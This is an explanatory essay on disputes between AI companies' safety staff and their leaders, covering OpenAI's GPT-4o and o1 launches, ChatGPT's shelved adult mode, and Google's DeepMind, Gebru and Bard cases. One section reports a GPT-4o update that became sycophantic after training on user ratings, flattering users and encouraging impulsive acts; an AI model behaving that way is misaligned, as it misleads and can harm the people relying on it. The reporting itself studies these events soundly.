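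A safety researcher later found that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. OpenAI had rated it "medium" and had said it would not release a model rated "high". The company replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. Safe use is some evidence about common harms but little evidence about persuasion, because people talked into a false belief don't normally report it. Outsiders can't judge whether the tests were flawed without seeing them.

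OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI had also held back some audio and visual features for more safety work. The preparedness representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed" and he didn't want to repeat it. One of the Post's anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." These statements can be reconciled, because the team could have run every planned test in a week and still have had no time to check surprising results or design new tests.

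Murati made the final decision about testing time, but by then she was defending a date that the company's leaders had chosen. The objectors had little leverage over her. An alarming result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but they expected the model to pass. They could also have refused to finish or resigned, but that would have been a large step to take over a model they thought was probably safe. They got the fallback plan and, afterwards, a promise of more testing time. William Saunders, an engineer who had resigned in February, said he had already noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates.

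### The dispute over o1

OpenAI's next major model was o1, which was better at reasoning and mathematics. Kahn and colleagues reported that Altman pushed to release it almost as soon as the company had trained it. Some staff thought it was too inconsistent and not safe enough. Many teams under Murati believed it was not yet a proper product, but the leadership overruled them, and OpenAI unveiled it on 12 September 2024. The post-training team, which makes a model's answers safer and more helpful, was still refining o1 weeks later, although it normally finishes before a launch.

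According to a source, Altman was in a hurry to launch largely because OpenAI was raising as much as $7 billion at a $150 billion valuation, and he wanted to show investors that it was still ahead. If so, investors influenced the launch even if they didn't ask for anything.

The evidence about o1 is thinner than for GPT-4o because the main claims seem to rest on one anonymous source. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said the release had involved rigorous evaluations and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely. Their statement does not address some of the objections, which were about quality, because a model can pass its safety tests and still be an unfinished product.

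Some objectors worried about safety, and others thought o1 didn't work well enough. Researchers had already fought one another over the project. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, wrote of "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1" with Barret Zoph, who ran post-training. The opposing sides in this case were the chief executive and a large part of the technical staff.

The objectors' strongest threat was to leave in the middle of the funding round, when investors were watching for signs of trouble. Murati, McGrew and Zoph all announced on 25 September that they were leaving. Altman said they had decided independently and amicably, and Murati's spokesperson denied that the rush to release models had played any part, so there is no good evidence that they left in protest. OpenAI released only a less capable preview of o1 and a smaller version for mathematics and coding, but Kahn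 and colleagues don't say that the objections caused this. The objectors don't appear to have obtained any delay.

After the departures, Altman told employees that he would oversee the technical staff himself for the time being. A safety team that wanted more time would no longer have an executive like Murati between it and the chief executive. OpenAI had also grown from fewer than 800 employees to nearly 1,800 since November 2023, and many of the new hires came from commercial fields. Some current employees looked forward to fewer arguments now that colleagues they considered too worried about safety were leaving. Hirschman predicted something similar for organisations whose strongest critics resign first.

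### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. In the last stage of training, several reward signals score a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and the company thought this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Joanne Jang, the head of its Model Behavior team, said they "didn't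 bake in enough nuance" when using the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

Before launching a model, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's skills and personality, and safety tests that could block the release. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, in which it gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version.

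The automated evaluations looked good, and users liked the new version, but some of the expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage, so it had no score to weigh against the good results. The company said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

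OpenAI treated good results with users as a reason to set aside its testers' worry, but those results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose the testers' unease meant there was a 30 per cent chance that the model was sycophantic, and that a sycophantic model would do well with users 90 per cent of the time and a sound one 60 per cent. A good result then raises the chance of sycophancy to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a good result should increase the testers' worry whenever flattery makes that result more likely.

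A later New York Times investigation, which appeared in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported that users were more likely to return daily to the winning version, known internally as HH. The Model Behavior team said HH felt off. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management put engagement first and approved it. OpenAI, however, wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some had worried more about tone and style.

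The company has a reason to describe the warning as vague, since that makes its decision easier to excuse, and employees may remember their objection as clearer than it was. Either way, someone expressed doubt before the launch and the leaders went ahead. They had also seen an earlier sign of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received a flood of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

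OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

The company then changed several of its launch rules:

- It would treat behaviour such as sycophancy, deception, unreliability or a bad personality as a possible reason to block a launch.
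- It committed to blocking launches on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It added sycophancy tests to the deployment process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight.
- Some models would go first to volunteers willing to give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's review doesn't name the person who approved the update. The testers had no power to block it, and there are no reports that they threatened to resign. Their warning was about personality, which the company had treated less formally than the risks covered by its preparedness rules. Even so, they gained more in writing than the safety staff had in any of the earlier disputes, probably because anyone could see the flattery by opening ChatGPT. Users can't see a shortage of chips for research on future systems, or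 a week of hurried testing if nothing goes wrong.

The new rules still left OpenAI's leaders to decide when a tester's impression was serious enough to stop a launch. A rule with a clearer threshold may not stop anyone either. In July 2026, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI models might already have crossed a threshold that required the company to pause development under its policies.

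## ChatGPT's adult mode: an override that was reversed

Employees and outside advisers warned OpenAI's leaders in detail about what could go wrong with their plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. These warnings were much clearer than those about the company's flattering update, when testers could say little more than that it felt off. The leaders decided to proceed with the plan anyway, then postponed the feature twice and shelved it before any customer had used it.

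### From a ban to a promise

OpenAI's safety staff wrote the original ban on erotica, according to *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In early 2021, executives noticed that much of the traffic from one business customer, a text adventure game called AI Dungeon, was sexual. The game sometimes steered players into scenes of violent sexual exploitation that they hadn't asked for. OpenAI removed the game, and late that year safety employees put the ban into some of the company's first content policies. Their moderation tools could not separate ordinary erotica from scenes involving minors or a lack of consent. The staff also feared that erotica would crowd out all other uses of the models.

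Some people at OpenAI disliked the ban. In mid-2024 the company said it was exploring how to allow erotica in "age-appropriate contexts", and that year a group of employees and executives suggested several pornography-related products. Colleagues replied that OpenAI was already struggling to protect its users' mental health, and the ideas went no further.

In August 2025, Altman still sounded opposed to an adult mode. He told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had resisted the temptation to add things like a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He said such things could "juice growth" but would conflict with the company's long-term goal.

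On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' well-being. Hours later Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he hadn't warned his employees and that the timing annoyed some of them. Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) cites several people who said the announcement was unplanned and surprised the company's press team. Anyone at OpenAI who opposed the feature now had to persuade the chief executive to go back on a public promise.

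### Freedom and growth

Altman mainly argued that adults should be free to use AI as they want. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films, which adults may watch and children may not. The company would still forbid content that harms others and would treat users in a mental-health crisis differently. Some employees also disliked the ban because they worried that it relied on the same logic people had once used to suppress other culturally taboo subjects, such as LGBT content.

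OpenAI also planned to limit the feature to text, with no erotic images, voice or video. A spokeswoman described the content as smut rather than pornography. She said the company trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users and had a plan to monitor the long-term effects.

The leadership had a commercial motive too. Altman had suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue, according to Hindustan Times. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) noted that he made the announcement amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. There was evidence of demand. The investment firm Ark Invest found that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5 per cent of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5 per cent a year earlier (Fortune, 2025).

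A commercial motive doesn't make the argument for freedom wrong. But that argument applies only to adults, so it depends on whether OpenAI can tell adults from children. Within a day or so of the announcement, the businessman Mark Cuban doubted that it could. He predicted that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT, and added that nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be.

### A council that could only advise

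The well-being council's members specialised in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) names six of them, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* puts the total at eight. OpenAI had already consulted some of these experts about parental controls, and their advice affected which controls it built first and how it worded its messages to families. When it announced the council, however, OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

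Council members had strong reservations about adult mode early on. At a meeting in January 2026, OpenAI's representatives told them the company was going ahead anyway. The members were unanimous and furious, according to people familiar with the meeting. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes the members' response as a unanimous vote, but the Journal's report doesn't mention a vote.

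OpenAI overrode advisers who had no formal place in its hierarchy. It could launch without their approval, and they had no staff or chips to withhold. They could resign or go public, which might embarrass a company that had introduced them as evidence of its concern for users. By mid-March someone had described the meeting to reporters.

### Employees and a disputed dismissal

Employees' objections overlapped with the council's. Internal documents the Journal reviewed listed compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drift towards more extreme or taboo material, and the displacement of offline relationships. Other staff asked what erotica had to do with OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to their decision to leave, saying that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family" (Business Today, 2026).

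The worry about dependence had some basis in how people already used chatbots. A counselling company's survey of 1,012 American adults, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, found that nearly a third had had at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports a Brigham Young University finding that about one in five people had used AI to simulate a romantic partner. Neither figure shows how many were harmed, or whether explicit text would strengthen such attachments.

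Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, also opposed adult mode. OpenAI dismissed her in early January after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's summary of another Journal report. The company says she discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She told the Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." OpenAI said that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company". The published reports contain no evidence that settles the dispute, and her opposition to the feature doesn't establish why she was dismissed.

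### Twelve per cent of minors

OpenAI doesn't know most users' ages, so it built a system that estimates from their behaviour whether they are over 18. At one point this system classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so if that rate applied to all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million as adults.

The number of minors who reached erotic conversations would probably have been smaller, because many of those misclassified would never have asked for erotica. The 12 per cent figure also describes only one moment, and the Financial Times later reported an error rate of "over 10 per cent". A second check might have reduced the number further, but reports conflict on whether there would have been one. Business Today wrote that users would probably have to verify that they were over 18, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI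 shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) described a system that relied on prediction instead of hard identity checks.

The second check could greatly reduce the number of minors who get through. Suppose, using invented proportions, that a quarter of the 12 million tried to use adult mode and an identity check stopped four-fifths of those. About 600,000 minors would get through, compared with 3 million without the check. Even the lower number is large for a feature that OpenAI meant to keep from children altogether.

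Some minors would also get in without being misclassified, for example by using a parent's account. Others might learn to write like adults once they had a reason to. The 12 per cent rate doesn't include either group, and these seem to be the minors the council had in mind.

OpenAI could have made the system stricter, but that would probably have locked out more adults. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026, according to Axios, or roughly 800 million adults if 100 million were minors. A stricter threshold that halved the share of minors mistaken for adults, from 12 to 6 per cent, would exclude 6 million more minors. If it also raised the share of adults mistaken for minors by two percentage points, it would lock out another 16 million adults. Adults were already complaining that ChatGPT had mistaken them for teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’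 for ChatGPT*.

The spokeswoman said the system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof. Even if both points are true, they don't show that the system was good enough for adult mode, since an error rate that is tolerable for hiding violent stories from teenagers may be far too high for keeping them out of sexual conversations.

Another technical problem was that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and reversing this was harder than its engineers expected. Models trained on datasets that included sexual content also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which proved difficult to filter out. OpenAI had seen a similar problem before ChatGPT existed. If a user of its early developer interface described a man and his daughter entering a room, the model would continue with incest an "uncomfortable amount of the time", one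 person told the Journal.

### Two delays and a hold

OpenAI missed its December date for adult mode after Altman declared a "code red" and moved teams to work he considered more urgent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*. The delay, to the first quarter of 2026, also gave staff more time to improve the age checks.

In early March the company postponed the launch again, this time without setting a new date. A spokesperson said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as improving the model's intelligence and personality. The company said it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the feature right. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that internal concerns and technical challenges had also contributed to the delay.

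On 26 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, and the company confirmed that it was on hold. Staff had discussed scrapping it altogether, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before making any product decision. The council had raised similar concerns in January.

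### What changed the decision

By January, the leaders had heard the safety objections and decided to proceed anyway. The objections may still have had a delayed effect. Employees kept raising them, and in March the public learned what the council had said. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that public pressure over child safety and mental health had been growing since the announcement.

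Technical failures explain the delays well, but they don't seem to fully explain what OpenAI said at the end of March. A company that can't keep children out, or stop its model from writing about incest, has good reason to wait. In early March OpenAI more or less promised to launch once the software worked, as a company waiting only for better software normally would. By the end of the month it was promising research into whether people should have such conversations with a chatbot at all, a question that better age checks wouldn't answer.

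Some investors had meanwhile asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. Axios reported that a scandal over sexual images made by a rival's chatbot had alarmed them. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock-market listing as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, which probably gave investors more influence. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but this was its own inference. None of the reports names the investors, gives a date for their objection or describes a threat to withhold money.

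Their objection also partly overlapped with the safety staff's. The Next Web counted at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and OpenAI had just listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. Investors who cared only about money therefore had a reason to worry about some of the same harms as the council.

The strongest evidence for competing priorities is that OpenAI also cut other consumer products. In the same week it closed Sora, its video app, and it also scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT, because it wanted to concentrate on coding tools and a "super app" for work. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania's law school told Axios that he saw "a pure business decision", much like closing Sora. However, Sora used a great deal of computing power for the revenue it earned, and there is no sign that text erotica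 would have had the same problem. A general retreat from consumer products explains why the leaders were willing to drop adult mode in March, but they had less to gain from dropping it than from dropping Sora unless they also thought it was risky.

The most plausible explanation is that the objections and technical problems kept the feature from launching on time, and by late March the leaders no longer thought it was worth the trouble. The evidence can't show whether they would have launched it if the investors had been enthusiastic or the age checks had worked. Nearly all the inside information comes from anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, and other articles mostly repeat those two newspapers' reporting. None of this coverage identifies who made the final decision or what persuaded that person.

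Adult mode doesn't appear to have returned. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, said in September 2026 that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests. OpenAI had launched a separate version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds in August, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

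## Google: research and safety staff inside a large listed company

OpenAI's leaders were raising money during some of their disputes with staff, and investors' doubts may have helped to end adult mode. Google funds its AI work from an existing business, chiefly search advertising, so its executives can delay a model without worrying whether outside investors will fund the next year's work. But its researchers depend on those executives for salaries and chips, and a successful competitor can threaten the business that funds them.

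### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for $400 million in 2014. According to Sifted, DeepMind then operated largely independently for years, using its parent's money and hardware while choosing much of its own research.

DeepMind's founders wanted legal protection for its independence. One of their proposals was a structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build. The Wall Street Journal reported this in May 2021, citing people familiar with the plans, and Slashdot excerpted the article in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The founders also wanted more control over research decisions, according to *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

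Google ended the talks in April 2021, after several years. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told his staff on a video call. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

The structure DeepMind's founders proposed might have let someone outside Google's management refuse a use that Google wanted, depending on its terms. The ethics board let DeepMind object to such a use, but most of the people hearing the objection would work for Google. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar weakness, since the chief executive appoints its members.

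DeepMind was in a poor position to insist on more because it couldn't pay its own costs. In 2019 it lost £476.6 million on revenue of £265.5 million (Thomson, 2020, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*). That revenue seems to have come largely from its parent. In its 2020 accounts, DeepMind described its turnover as payment for research and development, and said it provided such services to other companies in the group.

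DeepMind's administrative expenses also rose from £568 million to £717 million in 2019, mainly because of technical infrastructure, staff and related charges, according to its accounts for that year. In the same year, a Google company in Ireland waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest that DeepMind owed, more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss.

An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of chips and of roughly half a billion pounds a year. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft had money and computing power ready for them. DeepMind was negotiating with Google, which both supplied these resources and owned the laboratory, so the founders couldn't take it to another backer without Google's consent, although they could have resigned and started again with fewer resources.

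Google also stood to lose much of what it had bought, because DeepMind's researchers could quit. This may explain why it negotiated for so long and interfered so little. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Google kept formal authority over DeepMind's research while DeepMind had real authority, an arrangement that becomes difficult when the owner needs the research for a product.

### The paper on language models

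Google had a second large AI laboratory, Google Brain, in California. Its Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, studied the social harms of AI and advised the company on avoiding them.

The team had helped to restrict at least one product, Google's face-recognition service. It recognised only public figures, and Google offered it only to carefully vetted media companies. Microsoft and Amazon sold face-recognition services that customers could use for almost anything, including police work. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, notes that Google gave up potential revenue to its competitors by accepting these limits. Google could probably afford this easily, because face recognition was not how it made its money.

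Language models were closer to Google's main business. By 2019 its search engine used one called BERT to understand long queries. In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 colleagues had met to discuss the future of language models without inviting anyone from their team. That month Gebru began writing a paper on the models' risks with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others.

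The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, reviewed earlier research and contained no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks in the draft:

- Training large models uses a great deal of energy. This mostly benefits wealthy organisations, while climate change hits poorer communities hardest.
- The training data are too large for anyone to check, so they can contain racist or sexist language and underrepresent people who write little online.
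- Companies put effort into models that manipulate language well, and so neglect research on systems that might understand it or need less data.
- The text is convincing enough that people can use it to mislead others, and readers may trust a wrong translation.

Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later, according to Vice. In late November Megan Kacholia, her manager's manager, told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable. Kacholia also gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of the paper's supposed flaws, which he could read aloud to Gebru but not send to her. Gebru says one complaint was that the paper was too bleak about the technology.

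Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, defended the decision in an email to staff. Platformer published that email and one from Gebru in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before their deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had then submitted it without waiting for feedback. A staff letter disputed the two-week rule, citing data from internal reviews. Gebru wrote that she had told the communications and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates.

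Dean also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. But the draft had 128 references and, according to MIT Technology Review, mentioned some research on both subjects while arguing that these efforts weren't enough. Bender said she was open to adding other references. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the paper. Dean's criticisms may have had some merit, but missing citations are easy to fix, so they are a better reason to ask for revisions than to order a withdrawal.

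### Two disputed departures

On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made the process more transparent in future. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had made sure her team was stable. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing.

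Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately, saying parts of the second email were unfit for a manager. Google says Gebru resigned, and Gebru says Google fired her, but their accounts of the events differ less than this suggests. Gebru had said she would leave at a later date unless Google met certain conditions. Google refused them and chose an earlier date.

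Mitchell believed that racism and sexism had contributed to Gebru's departure. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, Mitchell wrote a script to search her own work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules and taken confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both statements could be accurate, and neither shows whether Google would have dismissed someone else for the same search.

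Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. One employee with experience of research reviews said resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival "responsible AI" teams, which worked more closely with product units, thought Gebru was intruding on their area of work. She had also clashed with managers over discrimination, and some colleagues found her confrontational. Google said her managers had been secretive about the feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company. Any of these could have mattered, which weakens the case as evidence of commercial censorship.

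More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's treatment, but Google was large enough to lay off about 12,000 people in a single round two years later. OpenAI's directors gave in to 700 employees, who were nearly the whole company. A few Google employees resigned over Gebru's treatment, and Bengio left for Apple, but the search and advertising businesses could continue without them.

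The protesters won some concessions. Dean apologised for the company's lack of sensitivity, and Google began to consider progress on diversity when assessing senior executives. Marian Croak, an engineering executive who had shown interest in the paper, took charge of the responsible-AI teams and promised to double the number of ethics staff. But Google decided that research on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. This gave product units more influence over the research most likely to reflect badly on their products.

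### Bard's risk review

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no comparable chatbot on the market. Employees told reporters that the company had been cautious about the technology's power and about ethical problems. Before ChatGPT's launch, Google's own engineers sometimes had trouble getting access to its most advanced models.

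Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that senior leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 and accepted more risk. They reasoned that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. The article draws on internal documents and 18 current and former employees.

Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, then called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, the staff who checked products against the company's AI principles. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready. Products would still need to score 100 per cent in some, such as child safety. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough, rather than 99.

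Employees who tested Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, found serious errors. One reported that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving advice could kill someone. In February an employee asked Google not to launch Bard, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

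Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with better guardrails and suitable disclaimers. This plausibly describes an ordinary escalation, but her statement doesn't make clear whether the leaders also received her team's conclusion that Bard wasn't ready. Executives who read a list of risks may ask how to reduce them, but if they had received a recommendation against launching, they would have had to reject it openly to go ahead.

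Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The conditions on the launch may also have reduced the danger, though Gennai didn't say which came from her reviewers.

Before ChatGPT, Google's large revenue allowed it to be patient, because a flawed chatbot could damage its reputation while adding little to its income. Once executives feared that ChatGPT would draw people away from search, protecting that revenue became a reason to hurry. Reviewers now had to justify a delay to leaders who thought it might endanger the company's main business, even though Bard's bad advice was as dangerous as it would have been without a competitor.

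Google's ethics and safety staff had little formal power. Two employees said research papers had to go through review, but ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside the cloud division. If so, most product managers could launch a product built on a language model without an ethics review, although Gebru had needed permission to publish a paper about such models. Staff responsible for the safety of new products said the company had told them not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. At least three members of the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programmes, had lost their jobs in January's layoffs.

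### The merger and its consequences

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. DeepMind, which had sought legal independence two years earlier, was now responsible for the models Google needed to compete with OpenAI. Its leaders gained more staff and a more important job, but Google had much less reason to let them work independently.

The merged laboratory's researchers later fought the company over military work. In 2018, after employees protested against a defence contract called Project Maven, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

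*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June over the agreement. He said he had campaigned internally for months and tried to recruit Dean, by then chief scientist, as an ally, without result. Andreas Kirsch, another research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

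Employees won the 2018 promise by protesting, but they couldn't make it last. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had signed similar agreements with the Pentagon, so Google's leaders could expect a competitor to take the work if they refused it. In May, some London staff began seeking union recognition to regain influence. A union could help them act together without relying on a crisis like OpenAI's. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. A spokesperson said the company would negotiate in good faith.

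Researchers who could improve Gemini had more leverage. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left for Anthropic. An engineer told Nolan that Google was offering some staff large retention and equity bonuses. Google can afford these, but employees said researchers also wanted to join competitors before their stock-market listings, when shares might still rise hugely. Alphabet, Google's parent, can't easily offer the same prospect because it has been listed for years.

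### Who decides on a Gemini release

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google didn't replace him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs daily operations from California and reports directly to Pichai. Dean left with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

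Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters and reduced DeepMind's independence. One described it as a small step in a longer trend. Google disputed this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Pichai could already overrule Hassabis, so the formal authority has hardly changed. But Hassabis may have been harder to overrule than a senior vice president, because he was a co-founder and Nobel laureate whose resignation would have embarrassed Google.

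It is hard to tell from Google's published rules who approves a Gemini release, because the safety framework that Stelling and colleagues rated no longer named the internal councils involved. Under the August reporting lines, a dispute that Kavukcuoglu couldn't settle would presumably go to Pichai, who is also responsible for search, advertising and the cloud business. He can accept a delay more easily than the head of a start-up, but he also hears from more product units that want the model.

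Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026, promised it for June and then missed several dates. In early August it was still unreleased, and a spokesperson said Google was testing it. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritise coding, and Google acknowledged that it needed to improve there. A months-long delay because a model can't compete is weak evidence about whether a safety team could have stopped it. The face-recognition service is much better evidence that Google's reviewers can restrict a product, since the Ethical AI team argued for the limits and Google accepted them even though it lost some sales.

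## Meta and xAI: companies controlled by one founder

Sundar Pichai now has the final say in disputes at Google DeepMind, and he answers to Alphabet's board. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI each run their company and control most of its shareholder votes, so they choose the boards they answer to and don't risk their jobs by ordering an unpopular delay. If fear of dismissal keeps leaders from imposing safety limits, these two should find it easiest to impose them.

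### How the founders keep control

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg controlled 99.8 per cent of the Class B shares on 1 April 2026, which gave him 60.8 per cent of all votes. He held about 13.5 per cent of all shares.

If a founder owns a fraction s of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder casts 10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s) of the votes. That is more than half whenever s is above one eleventh, or about 9.1 per cent. Zuckerberg could therefore sell almost a third of his stake and still outvote everyone else combined, assuming the shares he sold became one-vote shares.

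The other shareholders can do little more than show that they disagree with Zuckerberg. The backers of a 2025 proposal on human rights calculated that it won over 46 per cent of the votes cast by shareholders other than him, according to ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026). On the 2026 figures, those shareholders hold only 39 per cent of the votes, so the same level of support would be about 18 per cent of the total if everyone voted. Some shareholders have asked Meta to publish the results separately for each class of share, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The board also opposes this request, which Zuckerberg can defeat alone.

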